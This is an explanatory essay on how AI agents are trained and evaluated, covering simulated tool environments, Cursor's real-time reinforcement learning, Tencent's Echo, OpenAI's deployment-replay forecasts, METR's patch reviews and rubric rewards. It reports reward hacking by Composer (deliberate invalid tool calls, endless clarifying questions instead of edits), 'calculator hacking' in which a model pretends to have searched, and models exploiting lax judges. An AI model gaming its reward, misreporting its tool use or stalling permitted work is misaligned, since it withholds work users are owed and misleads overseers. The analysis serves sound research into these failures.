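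In the first test, an agent learned to answer questions using a web search tool that GTM simulated during training. The agent's score with the real search service rose from 0.328 to 0.418, compared with 0.424 for an agent trained with the real service. Each training step took 105 seconds with GTM instead of 661. GTM received the correct answer to each question and wrote its search results around it, an advantage that few simulators would have.

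The second test used a document retrieval tool, and Ren and colleagues removed everything similar from GTM's training data. The results showed that a simulator, like an agent, can perform poorly on tasks unlike those in its training data. The agent trained with GTM reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, which they attribute to accumulating errors. The agent trained with the real tool ended at about 0.40.

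Ren and colleagues also compared GTM's tools with over 39,000 real ones from a marketplace for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to software, and found that only a little over 20% overlapped. The real tools that GTM lacked were mainly connections to particular services, such as Slack, Discord and GitHub, along with server management and AI services. A workplace agent needs many of these, and they are hard to simulate without access to the service behind them. The search and retrieval tools in the tests are also easier to simulate because they only read data.

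### Simulated replies checked against running code

A second language model rated about 89% of GTM's replies acceptable, but such ratings mainly measure whether a reply is plausible. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated replies with the results of running the real code, using 400 tool calls from 167 executable environments. For each call, the simulating model receives the complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's source code, and must predict the reply and every change to the state.

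The team tested seven leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of state changes, where the models' scores ranged as follows:

| Changes to the state | Correct reply | Correct new state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 27–95% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 33–93% | 22–39% |
| 5 | 27–87% | 1–6% |
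| 12 | 23–56% | 0–10% |

The lowest reply scores partly reflect formatting, since some models left out the wrapper around a message. The errors in the state are more serious. Letting the models reason first didn't help much. With reasoning, they got 19–25% of states right on the original benchmark's state-changing calls, compared with 10–23% without it.

The standard is strict, because one wrong field makes the whole state wrong. Some fields contain the time at which the code ran, which no model could have predicted. Among failures with three or more changes, however, only 23–28% involved a field of this kind. The other errors included:

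- Forgotten side effects. Where a call should have created new records, the failed predictions left some out in 68–79% of cases. Returning a piece of equipment, for example, should also have added a log entry.
- Invented rules. A call submitted three valid wildlife observations. Three models rejected them for "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75, and a fourth called them duplicates made within a minute, although they were more than eleven days apart.
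- Ignored facts. The state showed a task as in progress, and DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already complete.

Long lists of changes were easier when they followed a pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

Four of the models gave the right reply but the wrong state in 50–64% of their failures with three or more changes. For example, an agent could read that Maria's call had moved, and have no reason to doubt it, when the simulator had left the old Thursday entry in place.

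These results are the strongest evidence against using a language model to replace a particular product. A simulator that only supplies variety can invent a customer's birth date without being wrong, but it still has to stay consistent with what it invented and judge the agent's work correctly. EnvSimBench doesn't measure consistency over a long session, though it does show how often models lose track of changes even when given the environment's state and code, neither of which Simia's simulator has.

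### Missing mechanisms and shared errors

The main weakness of domain randomization is that the agent prepares only for settings that P contains, and a developer can put into P only what the simulator can represent. Varying friction doesn't prepare a robot for a draining battery if the simulator has no battery. Similarly, if a developer randomizes every name and error message in a calendar sandbox but no colleague ever edits the calendar, an agent that never checks for changes does equally well in every variant.

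Zhou and colleagues' transition tests have this problem because they give an agent full credit for repeating the correct call after a timeout. On a live system, the first call may have gone through despite the timeout, so repeating it could send Maria two invitations. The benchmark varies the error message but not whether the action took effect, so it rewards persistence that could do harm in an office.

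Variety also fails to remove errors that all the environments share. Suppose a way of acting would earn v in real use and earns v + b + e_i in simulated environment i, where b is an error common to all the environments and e_i is specific to one. The average over n environments is

v + b + (1/n) Σ e_i

If the specific errors are independent and average to zero, the last term shrinks as n grows. The common error b stays, and training reinforces whatever b favours.

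EnvSimBench gives some reason to think that b is large for language models. On the equipment call, four models returned the same status value, which appears nowhere in the code. On the task that was in progress, three models wrongly refused to mark it complete, each giving a different reason. Mixing those simulators would vary the reasons given, but the agent would still meet the same false refusal. It might learn to give up on valid actions, though this is a guess, because Liu and colleagues didn't train agents in the faulty simulations.

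### Adding programs and real tools

Supporters of varied training can reply that a language model could write the environment's code once, and the program would then track the state instead of the model. EnvScaler, the system that produced the environments for EnvSimBench, works this way, and so do the service copies that the KwaiKAT Team generates from tool descriptions. The code may have the wrong rules, but it applies them consistently and developers can test it.

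This seems more promising than training better simulators. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 checked examples. It predicted 45.3% of states correctly, while the best of the seven large models predicted 42.3%. When a call made five changes, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was only 2%.

Writing environments as programs makes them reliable but doesn't ensure that they differ in useful ways. In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues recommend combining the reliability of code with the range of language models. They also point out that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct but have done far less to measure its diversity or fidelity. The argument for this view depends on agents meeting enough variety, which is hard to judge without such measures.

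Another remedy is to mix simulated and real practice. In Ren and colleagues' retrieval test, an agent that trained with GTM for 30 steps and then with the real tool for 70 avoided the collapse and reached about 0.41, as good as training with the real tool throughout. The mix saved only about 15% of the training time, since most steps still used the real tool.

Robotics offers ways to use less real data. Some researchers run the robot briefly in the real world and adjust the simulator's range of random settings to fit what happened. Others learn a correction that turns the simulator's predicted outcomes into real ones. In a position paper, Liu and colleagues recommend the second approach, known as grounding, for language-model agents too. A developer would still need records of how the real service responds, including when it responds badly.

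## The view that agents should learn from real use

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues consider the user the hardest part of a coding agent's production environment to simulate: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Cursor can give a training rollout the same kind of virtual machine that a customer gets, but it can't copy the customer, who words requests carelessly, changes her mind halfway through and deletes code without explaining why. Language models can play users, but they add errors of their own, as the studies that found an "easy mode" suggest. If the agent learns from real sessions, nobody has to model the user.

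The robotics framework seems to strengthen the case for training in production. The agent reads real requests, uses the real tools and gets real responses, which leaves no gap in three of the framework's four channels (observation, action and transition). A gap can remain in the fourth, reward, because there is no answer key. The whole approach therefore depends on how well a developer can infer from users' reactions whether the agent did a good job.

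### A new model every five hours

Cursor first learned from live users with Tab, the feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

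0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The model never receives p. It only receives rewards, and learns from them when to stay silent.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

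Cursor calls the version for its agent, Composer, real-time RL. One cycle runs as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to people who use Auto, the setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.
2. Software in the editor records what users do next, and Cursor distils billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts the model's weights.
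4. The new checkpoint goes through Cursor's test suites, including CursorBench, to catch anything that has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

This takes about five hours, so users may work with several versions of Composer in one day.

### Why the data has to be fresh

The hurry comes from the mathematics. Jain uses a standard result, the policy gradient theorem, to work out which change to the weights θ would raise the average reward J:

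∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the model's action and R is the reward. E is the average over actions drawn from the current model. Each training step changes that model, so yesterday's sessions came from a slightly different one.

Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose an early checkpoint asks too few questions, and users respond badly when it guesses. A few updates later, the model asks about the right number, but if training keeps using the old sessions, it keeps pushing the model to ask more. The only way to get fresh data is to release the new checkpoint and see how people react. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the next batch took 1.5 to 2 hours.

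In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, however, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano calls training on fresh data from real use "pretty inefficient". Processors sit idle while the data comes in, and each update has to be large.

Real use also provides only one rollout per request. His fellow guest Dmytro Dzhulgakov, of the infrastructure company Fireworks, notes that a simulation can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them. In the GRPO formula, a group of one has an average equal to its only reward and a standard deviation of zero, so it yields no advantage. Cursor therefore has to compare sessions in which different people asked for different things, and a low reward may mean that the agent did badly, that the task was hard or that the user was in a bad mood. Resettable environments were supposed to remove this luck, whereas large batches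 can only average it out.

Real-time RL also can't train an agent from scratch, because people won't use a bad one long enough to teach it. Cassano says that Cursor first teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation (for Composer 2, in copied Cursor sessions) and only then lets users improve it.

### The gains for Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test, in which some users get the new version of the model and others the old one:

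| Measure | Change for Composer 1.5 |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

They publish neither the baseline rates nor the number of sessions, so it takes some guesswork to tell how large a test would be needed to detect gains like these. A common rule of thumb for comparing two rates is

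n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

where n is the number of sessions in each arm of the test, p is the baseline rate and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Assume that 80% of edits persisted before the change, and read +2.28% as a relative gain. The rate then rises to about 81.8%, δ is 0.01824, and n comes to about 7,700 sessions per arm. If the gain was 2.28 percentage points instead, about 4,900 would do. Rarer events need far more. If 10% of sessions had a dissatisfied follow-up, detecting a relative fall of 3.13% would take about 147,000 sessions per arm. These figures treat sessions as independent, and since one person contributes many similar sessions, the real requirement is higher.

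Cursor has enough traffic for such a test, so the changes are probably real, but they are small. Latency also fell, which makes the changes harder to interpret, because people who wait less may well complain less even if the code is no better.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. In real-time RL, the grader is every step from the user's input to the final reward, including the rules for collecting and filtering data. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer exploited this grader.

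The first began with Cursor's reasonable decision to discard training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Because discarded examples could never earn a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Training could produce this behavior without any scheming by Composer. On hard tasks, it made every ordinary failed response a bit less likely but didn't penalize invalid calls, so their share grew. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

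The second hack was harder to spot because Cursor wants the agent to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user a question instead of making an edit that looked risky. Because of a quirk in the reward, this incentive never reversed, however many questions the agent had already asked. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

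Tab's reward gives 0 for silence and less than 0 for a bad suggestion, so the model scores higher by staying silent whenever it is unsure. That is the intended behavior for autocomplete, but an agent asked to fix a bug has to attempt it eventually, and the same reward structure would let it put off the attempt forever.

Jackson and colleagues concede that real-time RL offers more to exploit than simulation does, but they argue that cheating is harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so a hack shows up as a problem in the product and works like a bug report. The two cases only partly support this argument. Cursor found and fixed both hacks, but in the second, the reward drawn from users' behaviour caused the problem and the company's monitoring revealed it. Jackson and colleagues also write that a better score means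 a better model *if* the reward truly captures what users want, and that condition failed in both cases.

### Learning from what the user wrote instead

A reward tells the model how well it did, but not what it should have done. Users often supply that too, by correcting the agent's work. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe how the Chinese company Tencent trains on these corrections in CodeBuddy, its coding assistant. They write the process as

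C_0 → C_1 → C_N

where C_0 is the code before the agent acts, C_1 is the agent's proposal and C_N is what the user finally leaves in the file. Echo trains the model to go straight from C_0 to C_N.

The hard part is finding C_N in a continuous stream of typing. When the assistant makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor as two anchors. It tracks the text between them until the user moves to another file or changes one of the anchors, then extracts that text. The result is usually too long, since the user may have written a dozen more lines, so a language model trims it to the part that would have been useful at the time of the suggestion. Another check removes faulty code, passwords and personal information. The rest becomes data for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

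Some of the examples are empty because the right choice was to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best. A larger share made the model too reluctant to suggest anything, a problem similar to but milder than Composer's habit of asking questions.

The results inside Tencent Cloud cover five months, during which the team kept improving the process. The results for outside users compare a model trained on ordinary human-written data with the Echo model:

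| Users | Measure | Before | With Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud staff | Suggestions accepted | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Tencent Cloud staff | Share of code written by the model | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Outside users | Suggestions accepted | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Outside users | Share of code written by the model | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The gain for outside users is more interesting because the model had learned from Tencent's own programmers and could have picked up habits peculiar to them. Inside Tencent, the acceptance rate rose by 39% in relative terms, but the share of code the model wrote rose by only 9%. The model may have been making fewer or shorter suggestions, as one would expect after training on trimmed and empty examples. The paper doesn't describe a randomised comparison, so some of the five-month rise could come from other changes in the product or in how people used it.

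C_N can be flawed, although Dong and colleagues call it the "ground truth". They admit that it may contain a quick hack the programmer meant to clean up later. It may also contain the model's own mistakes. If a hurried user accepts a wrong suggestion and moves on, the error becomes the target for the next round of training.

Echo has so far worked only on code completion, where each suggestion is a single step. With an agent, the correction may come after hundreds of steps, and the final files don't show which steps went wrong. Dong and colleagues leave this to future work.

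### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Production records can also be useful for testing a model before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes how OpenAI replays them. The team takes a past conversation, with identifying details removed, and cuts it off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next response. Graders count how often these responses contain any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's results, and the team uses the count to forecast how the model will behave after release. Because the user's messages are real, the team doesn't need to simulate a person as long as it only needs one response, but the method can't show how the user would have reacted to that response.

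The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also cover, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Those tests consist of prompts that had caused trouble before.

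The exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming the new model would behave like the last one. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues traced the error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This kept the users and the model the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. Most of the largest errors came from there. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the cause was a difference between the replay and production software pipelines, which OpenAI has since fixed. This is good evidence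 for the first view, that environments should copy production closely, because using real conversations wasn't enough to prevent the errors.

### Simulating the tools from production records

Replaying an agent's session also requires tool responses, and OpenAI can't let an untested model loose on live systems to get them. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 play the tools, and gave it four aids:

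- The original session. An identical tool call gets the recorded response, and a similar call gets a plausible adaptation. Outages that occurred in the original can recur.
- The codebase as it was at the time, in a container, so that commands needing nothing from outside can actually run.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
- Read-only access to network services, to see what a request would probably have returned.

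They tested the idea on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. Another instance of GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs. With all four aids, that rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

That result is impressive given how poorly language models did as simulators in EnvSimBench. The aids explain much of the difference, since real code now tracks much of the state. But the judge reads only the session, so it could miss cases where the reply is correct but the underlying state is wrong, which was a common error in that benchmark. The judge was also the same model as the simulator, so it may share its blind spots.

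The calendar errand shows the remaining difficulties. If the new agent checks whether Friday at ten is free, which the original agent never did, the simulator can use its read-only access to look it up. But it will probably get today's calendar, and the original session took place weeks ago. If the agent then moves the meeting, the simulator can't change the real calendar, so it has to keep track of the move itself.

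Williams and colleagues used all this to forecast behaviour and didn't train any models on it. The same four aids could presumably be used to build a training environment, which would combine real requests with the many attempts per task that live users can't provide.

### Whose sessions, and with whose consent

All of these methods need records of people at work, and many of those people haven't agreed to be recorded for training. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company doesn't train on data from customers who turn on Privacy Mode. It may use code, prompts and editor actions from everyone else, according to the clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the company trains on sessions from consumer accounts, including those in its coding agent Claude Code, if the user has left the training setting on, but not on code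 from commercial customers. OpenAI's study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files.

These protections are sensible, but they skew the data. Companies are the customers most likely to want an agent that updates records and moves meetings, yet their sessions are most often missing. An agent that learns from real use may therefore be learning mainly from individuals' projects, which would leave a realism gap in a method meant to avoid one.

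When one company buys another, it may also acquire the consent that users gave for their data to be used. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor says that Privacy Mode applies to Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceX's AI unit, as it does to every other model. Cursor staff still investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, but the investigation doesn't establish that any had.

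Training office agents on real use raises a question of consent that coding tools mostly avoid. An employee who lets an agent read her inbox can agree to training on the messages in it, but the people who wrote to her have no setting to opt out.

Real-time RL also experiments on its users, because the algorithm has to try different actions to learn which ones work. Dzhulgakov points out that a failed simulated rollout wastes computing time, while a failed live one gives somebody a bad experience. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, but an office agent trained the same way would sometimes try a worse way of writing to customers. Each checkpoint has to pass tests beforehand, but these can only catch faults that someone thought to test for.

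### Approval, delay and traffic

Users' approval is easier to measure than correctness, and the two differ in predictable ways. The original GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on this number could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts the characters that users accept and then keep. Cursor's measure of whether edits persist has the same advantage. Neither measure catches a mistake that nobody notices in time. If the agent books Maria's call in the wrong time zone, it will be rewarded long before the mistake comes to light on Friday. If most users overlook the same kind of error, more data doesn't help, because averaging doesn't remove it, just as averaging across simulators doesn't remove an error they all share.

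Longer tasks make the feedback slower. Composer's users typically respond to an edit within an hour, and Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours between responses. They hope the feedback will be clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work. But on a five-hour cycle, Cursor would replace the model about nine times during a two-day task, and the data would no longer be fresh by the time the user reacted. Cassano therefore expects to lengthen the cycle again.

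A single verdict on a long session also carries little information about any one step. In its account of Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that one mistaken tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor's remedy still requires a person or system to find the mistake first. A written hint, such as a list of the tools that exist, is then inserted at that point to see how it changes the model's probabilities. Training moves the model towards the changed probabilities for that turn only.

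Finally, few developers have enough users. Tencent's assistant gets about 2.7 million requests a day (10,000 users with 273 each), and Tab gets more than a hundred times that. A company whose office agent handles 200 sessions a day would need 77 days to collect the 15,400 sessions for the A/B test above, and the test would only show whether one change had helped. Dong and colleagues describe the advantage of having many users as a "strategic moat", since a better agent attracts more users, whose corrections improve it further.

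Outsiders can get a little of the benefit from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers agreed to publish. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's private records. WildChat consists of chats, and the researchers caution that public data might not work as well for agents that use tools.

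## The view that the gap comes from training only on what can be checked

Suppose a developer had a perfect replica of a company, with the same calendar and mail servers, the same slow logins, and colleagues who behave exactly as the real ones do. An agent could practise moving Maria's call there a million times, but a program would still have to score each attempt. The program can confirm only that the call is now on Friday at ten, not whether the note to Maria was brusque or whether a sensible assistant would have moved a less important meeting instead. So even in this replica, training doesn't directly reward the agent for getting those parts of the job right.

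On this view, better simulation mainly improves agents' work on tasks that a machine can already grade. Learning from real users slightly expands what can be checked, but only to what users notice in time to give feedback.

### What makes a task trainable

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Other tasks are the reverse. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei's "verifier's law", from 2025, holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions:

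1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A developer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

Most benchmarks score each solution only as pass or fail, so they don't meet the fifth condition, but Wei notes that averaging over many examples still gives a graded score.

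In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, described the same idea in terms of how much an AI can practise. For an AI to practise a task, the environment has to be resettable, efficient enough for many attempts, and "rewardable", meaning that an automated process can score any attempt. Skill at other work has to come from generalization, which he can only hope for ("fingers crossed"), or from weaker methods such as imitation. Both writers expect AI to do much better on checkable tasks than on the rest.

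Calling this a "law" overstates the evidence. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, but he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few cases that could have contradicted him.

### How the selection works

Tasks and parts of tasks drop out at several points:

1. A developer looks for work worth training on. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories care mostly about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".
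2. Somebody tries to write a grader for each task. Work that calls mainly for judgement, such as deciding which customer to ring first, often drops out here.
3. The grader scores only part of the result. For a code change, it runs the tests and ignores whether the next programmer will be able to maintain the code. For an office errand, it compares databases and ignores tact.
4. The grader runs as soon as the agent stops, so effects that appear months later don't count.
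5. Benchmark builders face the same limits, so the published score mostly covers the kind of work that training covered.

The last step makes the loss hard to see. Take an invented job in which a machine can check 30% of the work. The agent succeeds at 90% of that part and 50% of the rest, so its overall success rate is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

The agent scores 90% on the benchmark but only 62% on the employer's work, a 28-point gap that would exist even if the simulation had no flaws. Raising the success rate on the checkable part to 100% would add only 3 points to the overall rate, while a ten-point improvement on the rest would add 7. But the 50% success rate assumed for the rest is a guess, because nobody has measured that work. If the true figure were 85%, the overall rate would be 86.5% and the gap would shrink to 3.5 points.

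The sum also depends on the job being a set of separate tasks. A single errand can include both a booking, which can be checked, and a note, which can't, and a rude note can spoil a correct booking. If the booking is right 90% of the time and the note 50%, and the two are independent, the whole errand goes well only 45% of the time.

### Code that passes the tests and fails review

Software allows a direct comparison, because an automatic grader and a human reviewer can assess the same code. In its *Research Update* (2025), the research organisation METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the programmers' tests, and METR excluded runs in which the agent found the original solution online.

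The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed changes to the code) and found none that a project could merge, or adopt, without further work. The table shows how often each problem occurred:

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
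| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four patches is a small sample. Even if half of all passing patches were fit to merge, four in a row would be rejected about one time in 16. More informative is METR's rough estimate that fixing the patches that passed would take about 26 minutes each, a third of the time a human took to do the average task from scratch.

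A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 issues in three of the projects. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

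The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the highest acceptance rate anyone could get from these reviewers and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. Based on its counts, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, and the maintainers would have merged a patch for about 21%. Dividing by 0.68 raises the 21% to about 31%. METR puts the remaining gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the passing patches would therefore not be merged, even after adjusting for the reviewers' strictness.

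Some features of the study may exaggerate the difference. The maintainers may have recognised a few of the human patches, which would raise the 68%. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. But the study may also understate the difference, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in every passing patch in its earlier study. The newest model dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better.

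Why the patches were rejected matters more for this view than how many were. Some didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, as the view predicts. Neither study shows that training on tests caused these faults. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so developers evidently can improve it. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the remaining faults.

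### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic graders also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). These alone make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark.

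In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. For example, one original patch fixed three issues, but the task described only one.

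If a developer trained on such tasks, most good solutions would earn 0, and GRPO would reinforce the rare attempt that happened to use the right name, perhaps because the model remembered it. OpenAI found signs of such memory when it tested GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a particular parameter, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that parameter from the software's release notes.

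The audit also matters for METR's 24-point difference, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If the tests reject much good code, the maintainers' true acceptance rate is higher and the difference is smaller. METR had maintainers look at 31 failed patches and found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 issues. This supports the assumption, but the sample is small.

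OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Engineers found 249 broken tasks, and a review by AI agents, with a human making the final decisions, found 200. One user who audited the whole set estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*.

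Some tests were too lax instead. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests probably explain some of those passes, and memory may explain others.

The audits only partly support this view. They show that even the standard example of checkable work often fails Wei's fourth condition, that the check should track quality. But developers can fix this part of the gap by repairing bad tests, without finding a way to measure tact or judgement.

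### Scoring guides instead of tests

For work that no test can score, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge which of them a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, all at the data company Scale AI, give the basic reward as

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. They use 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric for the note to Maria might require the new time with its time zone (essential), an apology (important), an alternative slot (optional), and no mention of the client who took her place (pitfall). A note that lacks only the apology earns 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. An ordinary test is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

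Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. In the rubric rows below, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score, which worked better than adding up weights.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
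| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

These are large gains for work that has no answer key. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to produce answers that this particular judge scores highly.

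*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later Scale AI study that Gunjal co-wrote, suggests that it did. The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed at 15–21% with the strong one. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

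A better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three checkers preferred the model trained under the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training made answers more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

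Mahmoud and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though their evidence for it is a correlation from single training runs. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain. A rubric's author can list those, but not every way an answer might be bloated or subtly wrong. The rubric therefore has the same bias towards what is easy to check, and an assistant trained this way might send Maria four paragraphs of apology.

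The model of a judge's score in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the difficulty precise:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the real quality, B is the judge's combined biases (such as favoring long answers) and ε is random noise. B doesn't average out, just as an error shared by all simulators doesn't. Reward hacking occurs when training raises B instead of r_true. B may be large for writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that ready-made judges, and even generated rubrics, systematically underrate expert human writing relative to fluent text from a model.

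*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model can't tune its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix faulty rubrics before training begins. Repairing the rubric seems the better answer to Mahmoud and colleagues' second problem, because dropping criteria can't add one that is missing. Developers can also keep using tests for whatever tests can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which a mix of checkable and rubric rewards did better than either alone.

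### Expert graders and delayed outcomes

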